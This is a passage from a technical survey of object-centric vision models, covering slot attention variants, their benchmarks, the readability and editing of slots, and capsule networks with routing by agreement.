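Slot models also transfer well to unfamiliar images. Didolkar and colleagues trained a model on COCO and tested it on six other datasets, most of them rendered scenes or indoor images with other kinds of objects. On most of these, the fine-tuned model did about as well as a model trained on the test dataset's own images, and on MOVi-C it did better. Models trained on rendered scenes transferred poorly to photographs. The experimenters set the number of slots to suit each dataset, which made the test slightly easier.

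### The ceiling set by a frozen target

More training images hardly help DINOSAUR, whereas most other kinds of deep learning keep improving with more data. When Didolkar and colleagues trained it on increasingly large subsets of COCO, up to 240,000 images, its performance levelled off at about 8,000 images on COCO itself and about 16,000 on other datasets. FT-DINOSAUR kept improving slightly on other datasets beyond that point, but the researchers considered the effect too weak to conclude that the model scales well.

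Đukić, Lebailly and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Object-Centric Pretraining via Target Encoder Bootstrapping*, blame the frozen target. A slot model can learn only what the target's features contain, and it apparently learns this quickly. The obvious remedy is to let the target improve along with the encoder. After each training step, the target's weights move a little towards the encoder's:

target ← τ · target + (1 − τ) · encoder

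With τ = 1 the target stays frozen, and with τ = 0 it is always identical to the encoder. Didolkar and colleagues varied τ in FT-DINOSAUR, and every value they tried below 1 gave worse results than the frozen target. FG-ARI on COCO fell from 48.5 with a frozen target to 37.8 at τ = 0.9999 and 23.6 at τ = 0.999.

Đukić and colleagues explain this as a conflict between the backbone, which gives similar features to similar parts of different objects, and slot attention, which is meant to put different objects in different slots. The encoder adapts by recording more about where a patch is and less about what it shows. A moving target picks up this change and gradually loses information about what the patches show.

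Their own model, OCEBO, therefore starts without a pretrained backbone, so that the encoder and the target learn about objects together. However, a target with random weights provides no useful training signal, so OCEBO filters the patches it learns from. It takes two overlapping crops of each image, and a patch in the overlap counts towards the loss only if its target features in each crop are among the nearest matches for its target features in the other. About 10% of patches pass this check in the first epoch (one pass through the training images), and about 70% pass after 200 epochs. Without the check, the slots settled on fixed regions of the image.

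The table compares OCEBO, trained on 241,000 COCO images, with models whose DINOv2 backbone was pretrained on 142 million images. EntitySeg contains varied photographs with careful outlines.

| | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | EntitySeg FG-ARI | EntitySeg mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 43.5 | 19.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 71.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 28.4 |
| OCEBO | 63.1 | 27.3 | 44.2 | 16.0 |

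Đukić and colleagues call this performance comparable, which is fair for FG-ARI given how little data OCEBO used, but OCEBO's outlines are clearly worse. OCEBO also still uses a frozen target in its last stage of training. Its masks lacked clear boundaries before that stage, which raised FG-ARI on MOVi-E from 44.0 to 54.8 in the version trained on 118,000 images.

OCEBO did benefit from more data. Increasing the training set from 118,000 to 241,000 images raised its FG-ARI on MOVi-E from 54.8 to 66.8, although its mBO fell from 25.8 to 22.1. The kind of image also matters. OCEBO reached an FG-ARI of only 46.0 on MOVi-E when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, most of which show one large object in the middle. Training slots at the scale of today's large vision models would therefore require a very large collection of crowded scenes, and Đukić and colleagues leave open how to build one.

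### Keeping a slot on the same object in video

It doesn't matter which slot holds the cube in a still image, but in video the same slot needs to stay on the cube from frame to frame so that a person can use the slot to follow it. Video models usually achieve this by starting the search in each new frame from the previous frame's slots instead of new random ones.

Slot models for video differ mainly in the training signal. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier designs. SAVi learns to predict optical flow, the movement of each pixel between frames, which helps because the parts of an object tend to move together. VideoSAUR predicts how similar each patch's features are to those of the patches in a future frame. SlotContrast adds a loss that makes a slot resemble its own earlier version more than it resembles the other slots.

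Slots still swap objects when something moves fast or disappears behind something else. Tran and colleagues trace part of the problem to the step in which each slot divides its attention shares by their total. Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall, and its slot gets a 5% share of every patch while another slot gets 95%. After the division, both slots have the same weights, so the ball's slot takes in as much new content as the other slot and starts to represent whatever is visible instead of the ball.

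Their remedy multiplies each weight by the square root of the original share. The factor is 0.22 for the ball's slot and 0.97 for the other, so the ball's slot changes much less while the ball is out of sight.

The second cause they identify is that one vector has to do two jobs. To rebuild the current frame, a slot has to record how the ball looks now, including its shadow and blur. To recognise the ball later, it should ignore these details. Tran and colleagues therefore split each slot into a local state ℓ for the current appearance and an identity state e for what persists. The query with which a slot searches frame t is

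qₜ = eₜ₋₁ + T(ℓₜ₋₁, Xₜ)

where Xₜ are the frame's patch features and T is a small transformer that estimates where the object is now. A gated recurrent unit then updates the identity from the new local state. During training, the losses that keep the identity stable cannot alter the local state.

Tran and colleagues report that their model beats earlier methods on FG-ARI by 3.7 points on MOVi-D, a set of rendered videos, and by 9.7 points on YouTube-VIS, a set of real ones. A slot with two parts, each with its own purpose, should also be easier to interpret, but these scores do not measure that. The model still depends on a frozen DINO encoder, so it has the same backbone problem that DINOSAUR had years earlier.

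### Models that learned from outlines

Slot models learn to separate objects without any outlines in their training data. Segmentation models are trained on images in which objects are already outlined, and some can now outline almost anything without identifying what it is. The best known is Segment Anything (SAM), which was trained on about 11 million images with more than a billion masks. High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) used only about 151,000 images.

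*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared both segmenters with slot models on MOVi-C and MOVi-E, datasets that neither segmenter had trained on. SlotDiffusion is a slot model whose decoder is an image generator.

| | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
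| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

On the crowded scenes of MOVi-E, the segmenters' mBO is more than twice that of the best slot model. Rubinstein and colleagues stress that HQES is data-efficient. It does train on relatively few images, but all of them came with masks, which slot models don't use.

Part of SAM's advantage comes from being able to produce as many masks as a scene needs. Didolkar and colleagues tested two versions of SAM on COCO. The largest version, with a free number of masks, scored 44.9 on FG-ARI and 56.9 on mBO. A smaller version limited to a fixed number scored 12.1 and 19.0, well below FT-DINOSAUR's 48.8 and 36.3. The result shows how much a fixed number of slots may reduce segmentation quality, but it isn't a reason to prefer slot models as segmenters, because nobody would choose to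 restrict SAM this way.

The size of the gap also depends on the score. Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2024) report averages over the unfamiliar datasets in *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning*, an earlier version of the same study. The unrestricted SAM led FT-DINOSAUR by 76.1 to 67.8 on FG-ARI and by 73.2 to 42.5 on mBO. They took these results as a sign that slot models were catching up, which is reasonable for telling objects apart but not for outlining them.

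### Using the masks to ignore backgrounds

Good masks are only useful if they help with another task. Rubinstein and colleagues tested whether masks help with a known weakness of image classifiers, which often rely on the background. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen water birds on water may misclassify one photographed in a forest.

The OCCAM method needs no training of its own. A segmenter or slot model first produces masks for the image. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to the object and enlarges the crop to full size. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then compares each crop with a phrase such as "A photo of X" for every possible class. OCCAM picks one crop as the main object and returns its class.

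Rubinstein and colleagues tried two ways of picking the crop. The first runs several CLIP models and uses their uncertainty about each crop to find the main object. The second picks the crop for which CLIP gives the correct answer the highest probability. The second way needs the true label, so it can't be used in practice, but they included it to find out whether errors come from the masks or from the choice among them.

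All results in the table use the same CLIP model. Waterbirds and UrbanCars contain images of birds and cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds, and their scores are accuracy on the worst-performing group of images. ImageNet-9 also combines objects with unrelated backgrounds. ImageNet-D contains AI-generated images of objects in odd places, such as plates in a swimming pool.

| Masks and choice of crop | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D | UrbanCars |
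|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, no masks | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 | 87.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, by uncertainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 | 95.2 |
| HQES, by uncertainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 95.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, with true label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| HQES, with true label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 | 100.0 |

HQES masks do at least as well as FT-DINOSAUR's slot masks under either rule. But the near-perfect scores that the paper emphasises all come from the rule that uses the true label. Under the other rule, masks still help greatly on ImageNet-D, but they help little on Waterbirds and hurt performance on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, slot masks with the true-label rule beat HQES masks with the other rule.

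With a stronger image encoder, OCCAM scored 78.5% on ImageNet-D, compared with 73.3% for LLaVA 1.5, a language model that accepts images. This comparison calls for the same caution, because OCCAM's score, unlike LLaVA's, again appears to rely on the true label.

Choosing crops by the true label could also inflate the scores because one of the many crops might yield the right answer by accident, such as a patch of water for a water bird. Rubinstein and colleagues checked this on Waterbirds, where correct masks of the birds exist. The rule picked something other than the bird in only five of 100 sampled images. Using the correct masks gave 96.7%, close to the 96.0% from HQES masks chosen with the label.

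These figures show where OCCAM's errors on Waterbirds arise. Even with perfect masks, CLIP falls 3.3 points short of 100%. Imperfect masks lower accuracy by about 0.7 points more, and choosing the crop without the label lowers it by another 9.2, which suggests that the choice of object is the main problem. Separable parts are meant to allow this kind of diagnosis.

Rubinstein and colleagues also used the masks to examine CounterAnimals, a dataset that shows animals in typical surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP's accuracy is 15 points lower on the unusual images, and the dataset's creators attributed the drop to backgrounds. When Rubinstein's team painted the backgrounds grey, a gap of 8.5 points remained, so the animals in the unusual images may be harder to recognise.

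### Is object separation a solved problem?

Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the goal of obtaining object-centric representations "has been largely achieved". The evidence for this is strong when the task is finding objects in photographs. If annotated masks are acceptable, there is little reason to use slots for segmentation. Rubinstein and colleagues also see no need for object-centric learning to avoid labels, and point out that infants learn from motion and depth as well as from still images.

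But OCCAM uses only the masks from FT-DINOSAUR, at most five per image, and discards the slot vectors. CLIP encodes the crops in every case. The experiment therefore compares two sources of masks. It doesn't test slots as representations, so it doesn't show which vectors would work better for reasoning about a scene.

A mask gives an object's location and outline. Slots also provide an explicit description of each object, which Didolkar and colleagues consider a principal advantage over SAM. Rubinstein and colleagues obtain descriptions from masks by encoding each masked crop separately. In one respect this is better than a slot, because painting the surroundings grey keeps neighbouring objects out of the description, apart from errors in the mask. A slot can contain information about neighbouring objects, because the patches of a vision transformer exchange information before slot attention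 groups them.

Cropping each object and enlarging it to full size also removes information needed for reasoning, such as which object is bigger and which is on the left. A later network could recover both from the masks, but someone has to design that step. OCCAM doesn't need it because it classifies a single object. Tests in which a model answers questions about several objects are more informative about how this loss affects reasoning.

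Annotated masks also fix in advance what counts as an object. Whether a wheel gets its own mask or belongs to the car depends on the people or rules that produced the training data. In slot models it depends largely on the number of slots, which is not much more principled. Some data have no outlines to annotate, such as the overlapping sounds and gravitational-wave signals that Houba studied.

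## What can be read from a slot

The visible part of a slot is its mask, which shows where the slot's content came from. A person can quickly compare the mask with the photograph. The rest of the slot is a vector, 64 numbers in the original slot attention model, and a good mask doesn't show what those numbers encode. A slot whose mask fits a red cube exactly may record the cube's colour but not its shape.

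### Recovering properties with probes

In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) trained four object-centric models, including slot attention and MONet, on five sets of artificial images. They then froze the models and trained probes to predict an object's properties, such as colour, shape, size and position, from its slot. Slots have no fixed order, so they also had to match slots to objects. For their main results, they used the pairing with the lowest total prediction error, which favours the models.

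The probes predicted most properties accurately, and linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, did about as well as small neural networks. Dittadi and colleagues also probed variational autoencoders, which compress the whole image into a single vector. Those probes usually did worse, though not always by much. The single vector seems to contain the information in a form that is harder to extract.

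The experimenters then gave one object per scene a new colour, a new shape or a texture taken from Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*. Predictions often became much worse for the altered object but barely changed for the others. Retraining the probes on altered scenes hardly helped, so the slot itself had probably lost the information.

This is good evidence that objects don't disturb each other's slots. It doesn't show that each slot has a single role, because the probes were never tested on predicting, say, the sphere's colour from the cube's slot.

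Textures make slots harder to read even when the model has trained on them. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, painted the objects in two of these datasets in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and left the backgrounds plain. MONet then grouped pixels mainly by colour, so one slot held fragments of several objects. Slot attention blurred the textures and kept the objects mostly apart, though it still split some of them. The probes did consistently worse on MONet's slots, but they only predicted properties that the textures had left unchanged.

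Across all the trained models, probe accuracy rose with the quality of object separation and depended much less on how well a model rebuilt the image. Larger slot vectors improved MONet's reconstructions but worsened its object separation, and beyond a certain size they made slot attention's training unstable.

Recent models still have gaps of this kind. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) introduced CODA, a slot model with an image generator as its decoder, and probed its slots on the rendered MOVi scenes. An object's category and position could be predicted clearly better from CODA's slots than from earlier models' slots, but its three-dimensional bounding box could not. The paper suggests that the DINOv2 backbone lacks the fine geometric detail needed to predict the box.

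Such results are hard to compare across papers. Ouyang and colleagues found that many papers on slot models skip property prediction or compare against only one earlier model, and that backbones and metrics vary. They had to retest four earlier models to get a fair comparison on photographs.

### Colour, shape and position in one vector

A probe that finds an object's colour in a slot doesn't show that the colour has a place of its own there. In an ordinary slot, a single number may depend on colour, shape and position together. Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022), in *Neural Systematic Binder*, measured this mixing with scores that start from the probes. For each property k and each number j in the slot, they computed how heavily the probe for k relies on j. After scaling these importances so that they add up to one over the K properties, the disentanglement of number j is

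Dⱼ = 1 − H(importances of j for the K properties)

where H is the entropy, a measure of spread, with logarithms to base K. If only the colour probe uses a number, D is 1. If the probes for colour, shape and position use it equally, D is 0, and if only two of the three do, D is 0.37. A second score, completeness, runs the same calculation the other way and is high when few numbers carry a property. Informativeness is simply the probes' average accuracy.

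Their model, SysBinder, divides every slot into blocks, with the aim that each block holds one property. Slots first compete for the image in the usual way. The model then cuts the content that a slot has collected into equal segments and uses each segment to update one block. Every block position has its own update network and its own "concept memory", a learned list of prototype vectors C. After each update, a mixture of prototypes replaces the block b:

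b ← softmax(b·Cᵀ / √d) C

where d is the length of the block. The block can therefore only express what its prototypes can express, which pushes it to specialise. Nobody tells the model which property goes where. But because each block position has its own weights, block 3 keeps its role from one image to the next, which "slot 3" does not.

Singh, Kim and Ahn tested SysBinder on three versions of CLEVR. CLEVR-Easy varies colour, shape and position. CLEVR-Hard also varies size and material, and has 137 colours instead of eight. CLEVR-Tex adds textures to the objects and backgrounds. On the first two, SysBinder nearly doubled the disentanglement and completeness scores of earlier models. In one trained model, grouping objects by their second block sorted them by colour, and grouping by the third sorted them by shape. On CLEVR-Tex, grouping by one block put all the spheres together despite their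 different surfaces.

The comparison with earlier models isn't quite equal, since SysBinder is allowed to use a whole block for a property while the others are scored only on single numbers. Removing the concept memory gave a more convincing result. The masks and the probes' accuracy stayed about the same, but disentanglement and completeness fell considerably. So two models can find the same objects and store the same facts about them, while one is much easier to read than the other.

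Slots may also be readable through directions instead of blocks. To look for such directions, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, in the October 2026 preprint *LinSlot*, rendered pairs of images that differ in one property of one object, such as a cube that is red in the first image and blue in the second. They then subtracted the object's slot in the first image from its slot in the second. If slots store properties additively, changing red to blue should produce the same difference for a cube in one scene and a cylinder in another. Cosine similarity measures how well the differences agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

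| | CLEVR-Easy | CLEVR-Hard | CLEVR-Tex | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot model | SLATE+ | SLATE+ | SLATE+ | CODA |
| Same change, different scenes | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Changes in different properties | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

SLATE+ is a slot model with a transformer decoder and no blocks. Its slots clearly have shared directions for properties, so part of the mixing that the disentanglement score penalises may only mean that these directions don't line up with single numbers in the slot. The agreement is far from perfect, though, since a cosine similarity of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, and 0.22 to about 77 degrees.

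Gandhi and colleagues attribute the weak result on MOVi-C to slots that cover too much or too little of an object. That is plausible, but they tested only CODA on MOVi-C and didn't test it on the CLEVR scenes, so the model, the harder images, or both could be responsible.

LinSlot first trains ordinary slots and then learns to split each one into blocks whose contributions add up to the slot. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard it scored higher than SysBinder on disentanglement and completeness, and on CLEVR-Tex it roughly matched the best earlier model. Singh and colleagues (2022), who introduced SysBinder, called its absolute performance "still far from perfect". In experiments that varied LinSlot's training, the full version scored 0.97 for disentanglement but only 0.73 for completeness, so each block is close to having a single role, but some properties are still spread over more than one block.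 All of this evidence comes from images of rendered solids.

### Editing a slot

The merging experiments of Chatzisavvas and colleagues showed that removing a slot can fail when other slots hold the rest of the object. Swapping and editing test more specific predictions. With SysBinder, the experimenters swapped the colour blocks of two objects in a scene and decoded the result. The objects exchanged colours but kept their shapes and places. Similar swaps worked for shape, position, material and size, including in combinations that the model had never seen.

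In a later comparison, Gandhi and colleagues found that SysBinder's swaps worked on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex, but worked poorly for size on CLEVR-Hard, even in its best training run. They also edited slots without blocks by adding a direction. For example, subtracting a red object's slot from a blue object's slot gives a direction that should turn another red object blue when added to its slot. In their examples, such edits changed the intended property.

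Both groups present these edits as pictures and judge them by eye, which is enough to show that the intended change happens. Small unintended changes are easy to miss this way, so a score for how much the image changes outside the edited object would be more informative.

How much an edit can show about the representation depends on the decoder. Slot attention's original decoder processes each slot separately, so editing the cube's slot can't change the colours that the sphere's slot produces, only how the masks divide the pixels between them. Much of the isolation is therefore built into the decoder. SysBinder's transformer decoder receives all slots at once, so a swap that changes only its target is stronger evidence about the representation.

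SysBinder also shows that separated parts can need further processing before a decoder can use them well. If the decoder receives all the blocks as one unordered set, the binding problem returns. When Singh, Kim and Ahn tried this, performance dropped severely and some training runs failed completely. The working version labels each block's role and mixes the blocks within each slot using a small transformer before passing them to the decoder.

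### Following a slot to an answer

In most uses of slots, another network combines them. This is usually a transformer, whose attention layers add information from the other slots to each slot's vector. After one layer, the vector that started as the cube's slot may also carry information about the sphere, and a language model has dozens of these layers. A correct answer about the cube's colour may then depend on several slots, or mainly on the wrong one.

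Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, studied this with language models that receive slots in place of ordinary image features. A small connector network translates the slots into the language model's input format. They first trained the connector alone on 558,000 examples, then the connector and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. They varied only the slot model, so differences in the answers reflect how well a language model can use each kind of slot.

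Phi-2, the smaller of the two language models tested, correctly answered 38.2% of the questions in GQA, a set of questions about photographs, when given random noise in place of the image. It answered 53.2% correctly with seven slots from DINOSAURv2, a version of DINOSAUR with a DINOv2 backbone, and 57.8% with DINOv2's own 196 patch features. The slots therefore provided about three quarters of the patch features' improvement over noise.

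A model with better masks can have less useful slots. FT-DINOSAUR had a much higher mean best overlap (mBO) on COCO than DINOSAURv2, 36.1 against 28.4, but answered fewer questions correctly on VQAv2, another set of questions about photographs (61.0% against 63.8%). In the experiments on artificial scenes, by contrast, models that separated objects well also gave accurate probes. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning the backbone on COCO made its features less general. They also report a slightly negative rank correlation between mask quality and accuracy, but four models are too few to show much.

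### A joint score for location and use

Singh and colleagues (2026) describe two faults that can go unnoticed when masks and answers are scored separately. In localisation fragmentation, a model captures what an object is but places it badly in the image. In representation fragmentation, it spreads one object over several slots, so it can answer correctly while relying on a slot that doesn't fit the object.

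An existing metric, grounded accuracy, deals with poor localisation. It gives each correct answer the overlap between the predicted masks and the true masks of the objects that the question is about, and gives each wrong answer 0. The new metric, attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA), counts only the slots that mattered most for the answer:

AwGA = (1/N) Σ [answer correct] · overlap(masks of the top K slots, true masks)

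The sum runs over N questions, and K is the number of objects that a question involves. AwGA ranks the slots by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each one. Suppose the mask of the cube's slot overlaps the cube by 0.8, and the model correctly names the cube's colour. AwGA is 0.8 if the cube's slot has the largest influence and 0 if the sphere's slot does.

They tested the metric on GQA questions that come with boxes around the relevant objects, and used the segmentation model SAM 2 to turn the boxes into masks. They left out images with more than seven boxes, which suits models with seven slots, and images whose boxes cover less than 10% of the area. All scores in the table are percentages, and the first four columns use Phi-2.

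| | Mask overlap | Correct answers | Grounded accuracy | AwGA | AwGA with Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 50.5 | 60.1 | 30.8 | 11.6 | 13.5 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 48.0 | 66.3 | 32.4 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 59.1 | 61.1 | 33.9 | 13.3 | 15.4 |
| SPOT | 53.8 | 64.1 | 38.5 | 12.8 | 15.1 |
| mFRESA | 56.9 | 67.6 | 39.2 | 13.9 | 15.9 |

mFRESA is the researchers' own model, which reconstructs pixels, DINOv2 features and a simple description of edges. It comes out ahead on AwGA, but the margins are small, and another table in the paper gives FT-DINOSAUR 12.8 instead of 13.3.

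The drop from grounded accuracy to AwGA matters more for interpretability than the ranking does. Every model loses roughly 60% or more of its score when only the most influential slots count. Taken at face value, this means the slots that most influence a correct answer often don't match the objects in the question, so a person who explained the answer by pointing at the object's slot would often be wrong.

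That reading depends on the measure of influence. With integrated gradients, which add up a slot's effect along a path from a neutral input, mFRESA's score fell from 13.9 to 9.5 and DINOSAUR's from 11.6 to 7.6. The models ranked similarly under both measures (rank correlation 0.77), so AwGA is more trustworthy for comparing models than for measuring how many answers are traceable. Deleting or replacing the top slots and checking whether the answer changes would test the attribution directly.

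A low score can also have more than one cause. A slot can contain information about neighbouring objects, so the language model may have read the cube's colour from the sphere's slot. In that case, the separation failed before the language model received the slots.

### Classifiers with one slot per class

A decision is easier to trace if the network does very little after the slots. *SCOUTER* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds an image classifier on this principle. It has one slot for each class, so a slot collects evidence for "heron" or "shark" and doesn't represent a particular object. The slots don't compete, because each attention value passes through its own sigmoid, which returns a number between 0 and 1. Several classes can therefore use the same patch.

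The score for class c is a plain sum over the locations i of the image:

score(c) = Σᵢ A(c, i) · f(i)

where A is the attention of the class's slot and f is the total strength of the image features at that location. If f is 4 at the bird's neck and 1 at its wing, and the heron slot's attention is 0.9 and 0.1, the two places contribute 3.6 and 0.1 to a score of 3.7. The attention map is part of the calculation, so nobody has to estimate afterwards which locations mattered to this last step.

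A training penalty on total attention keeps the highlighted areas small. In a second version of SCOUTER, Li and colleagues reversed the sign of the score so that each slot highlights evidence against its class. For a handwritten 7, for instance, the slot for 1 highlights the horizontal stroke.

The SCOUTER paper compared its explanations with those of established heat-map methods on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. With the strongest penalty, 93% of SCOUTER's highlighted area lay inside the box around the object, against 89% for the best earlier method. A second test removed the highlighted pixels step by step, which should make accuracy fall quickly if the explanation is right. Lower scores are better on this test, and SCOUTER scored 0.14 to 0.27, depending on the penalty, against 0.30 for the best earlier method. However, the earlier methods explained a classifier with an ordinary final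 layer, so some of the difference may come from the classifiers.

SCOUTER's losses in accuracy were mostly small. With the smallest backbone, it got 79.9% right on the ImageNet classes, compared with 80.8% for an ordinary final layer. The loss was larger on photographs of similar bird species, up to 3.8 points with the largest backbone. On a public set of eye images for diagnosing glaucoma, SCOUTER raised accuracy from 98.6% to 100%, and doctors confirmed that the highlighted vessels made clinical sense. Training became unstable with more than 100 classes, which Li and colleagues attribute to how hard it is to find evidence that all images of one class share and other classes lack.

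SCOUTER's sum accounts exactly for the last step, but it doesn't explain how the ordinary deep backbone computed f(i). A map that highlights a bird's neck shows where the evidence was, but not whether the classifier used the neck's colour, its curve or the water visible behind it.

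## Parts within wholes: capsules and nested slots

Slot attention returns a flat set of slots, so if one slot holds a car and another holds one of its wheels, nothing records that the wheel belongs to the car. A hierarchical network would record such relations by representing a face as eyes, a nose and a mouth in a fixed spatial relation, and an eye as a pupil and lids, much like the nested subsystems Simon described. The active parts and the links between them would form a parse tree, like the diagrams that divide a sentence into phrases and words. A person could see from the tree which parts led the network to detect a face.

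### Routing by agreement

The best-known attempt to build such a tree is the capsule network, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017). A capsule is a small group of neurons that represents one type of thing, such as a mouth, and outputs a vector. The vector's length stands for the probability that the thing is present, and its direction stands for properties such as position, size and tilt. If the face turns, only the directions of the vectors should change.

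Each capsule i makes a prediction for each capsule j in the layer above by multiplying its output uᵢ by a learned matrix:

ûⱼ|ᵢ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

The matrix encodes the fixed spatial relation between part and whole. It is used to compute where the face should be from the position and tilt of a mouth. An eye and a mouth in their normal places give the same prediction for the face, while a mouth above the eyes gives a different one.

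The input to capsule j is a weighted sum of these predictions, and a "squashing" function shrinks it to a length below 1 without changing its direction:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûⱼ|ᵢ

vⱼ = ‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²) · sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖

The weights c come from scores b, which all start at zero:

cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)  (sum over all capsules k in the layer above)

After each round, the scores rise with the agreement between the prediction and the result:

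bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûⱼ|ᵢ · vⱼ

Each part's shares add up to one, so wholes compete for parts as slots compete for locations. But each capsule has its own matrices, so it can't hold any object the way a slot can. The routing also differs from that in mixture-of-experts models, where a router selects which sub-networks run.

### Two parts that agree and one that doesn't

Suppose an image contains an eye, a mouth and a car's headlight, and the layer above has one capsule for faces and one for cars. Every part makes a prediction for both capsules.

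| | Prediction for the face | Prediction for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Mouth | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Headlight | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

In the first round, every share is 0.5. Squashing turns the face's input, (2, 1), into (0.745, 0.373), a vector of length 0.83. The eye and the mouth cancel out in the car's input, leaving (1, 0), which squashing turns into (0.5, 0). The eye's agreement is 2 × 0.745 = 1.49 with the face and 0 with the car. The headlight's is 0.745 with the face and 1 with the car. These agreements become the scores for the second round.

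| Round | Eye's share to face | Mouth's share to face | Headlight's share to face | Length of face | Length of car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

By the third round, the eye and the mouth are assigned almost entirely to the face, and the headlight mostly to the car. These shares are the branches of the parse tree. The angle between the face's direction and the direction predicted by the eye and mouth has fallen from 27 degrees to 9.

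### What the first capsule network achieved

The network of Sabour and colleagues had only one routing step, from 1,152 small capsules to ten capsules for the digits 0 to 9. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, its error rate was 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a conventional network with about four times as many weights. After training on undistorted digits, it recognised 79% of slightly rotated, stretched or sheared ones, compared with 66% for a conventional network. On pairs of overlapping digits, its error rate was 5.2%, compared with 8.1% for a conventional network.

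Routing helped most when two digits overlapped and the same strokes could belong to either. With a single round, the shares stay equal, so there is effectively no routing. Going from one round to three lowered the error on overlapping digits from 7.5% to 5.2%. On single digits, it lowered the error from 0.29% to 0.25% when the network also learned to reconstruct the image, and made no real difference otherwise (0.34% and 0.35%).

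The digit capsules were partly readable. Sabour and colleagues changed one of a capsule's 16 numbers at a time and decoded the result. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled a local detail, such as the loop of a 6, or mixed several properties. Because these edits were made to capsules for whole digits, they don't show that the capsules below stood for recognisable parts.

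### Why capsules did not scale

A readable hierarchy needs several levels, but capsule networks became less accurate as researchers added them. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) trained 121 capsule networks with different numbers and sizes of capsules and layers. Some learned from plain digits and had to recognise distorted ones (AffNIST), while the others classified small colour photographs into ten classes (CIFAR10). The table gives the best accuracy at each depth, in per cent.

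| Routing layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffNIST | 88 | 88 | 86 | 85 | 84 | 83 |
| CIFAR10 | 78 | 79 | 77 | 69 | 49 | 43 |

Many capsules in the deeper networks were dead, meaning their output stayed close to zero for every image. In a network with 16 capsules in each layer before the output, an average of ten were dead in the last of these layers. In the best AffNIST network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in one layer were dead.

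Training can't revive a capsule once its activity and outgoing weights are both near zero. The size of the update to those weights depends on the capsule's activity, and the training signal that reaches the capsule depends on the size of the weights, so both stay near zero. The output layer is the only exception, because the classification loss acts on it directly.

The living capsules didn't form a useful parse tree either. If the network parsed each image, a capsule should send its output to different wholes in different images. Mitterreiter and colleagues measured how much the shares of a capsule's output going to each target varied between images. They compared this variation with that of an ideal capsule, which sends its output to one target per image and uses all targets equally often. In the middle layers, the variation corresponded to fewer than two targets per capsule, so an active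 capsule sent its output along almost the same path every time. All capsules in the first layer were active for every image, so they probably didn't represent parts that only some images contain. Rotating, stretching or shifting an image also changed the capsules' lengths, which should have stayed the same.

The evidence against routing itself is more mixed than Mitterreiter and colleagues suggest. They say that networks with fixed, equal shares classify better, which holds for all 21 of the AffNIST networks they list. But on CIFAR10, routing did at least as well in all 21 networks and far better in some of the deeper ones, with 66% accuracy against 13% in one case. Routing can evidently help a network classify without producing a parse tree.

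Scaling was another obstacle. In the original design, each pair of capsules in neighbouring layers has its own matrix, so the routing layer would grow from 1.5 million weights for MNIST to about 44 billion for ImageNet. The best capsule variant that Mitterreiter and colleagues cite classified 60% of ImageNet images correctly, while the best conventional networks and transformers reached about 90%.

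They tested only the original routing method, though they expect similar trouble in other versions that use a softmax. *ParseCaps* (2024) presents a later version for medical images, with fewer and larger capsules in each successive layer, so the network is shaped like a tree. Its routing method reached 99.0% on MNIST, against 98.4% for the original, and needed much less computation. This is a real improvement, but a test on MNIST is little evidence that the method scales. In the same year, *FedPartWhole* (2024) still described capsule networks as struggling to match conventional networks and transformers on more complex images.

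### GLOM, a proposal for parsing without routing

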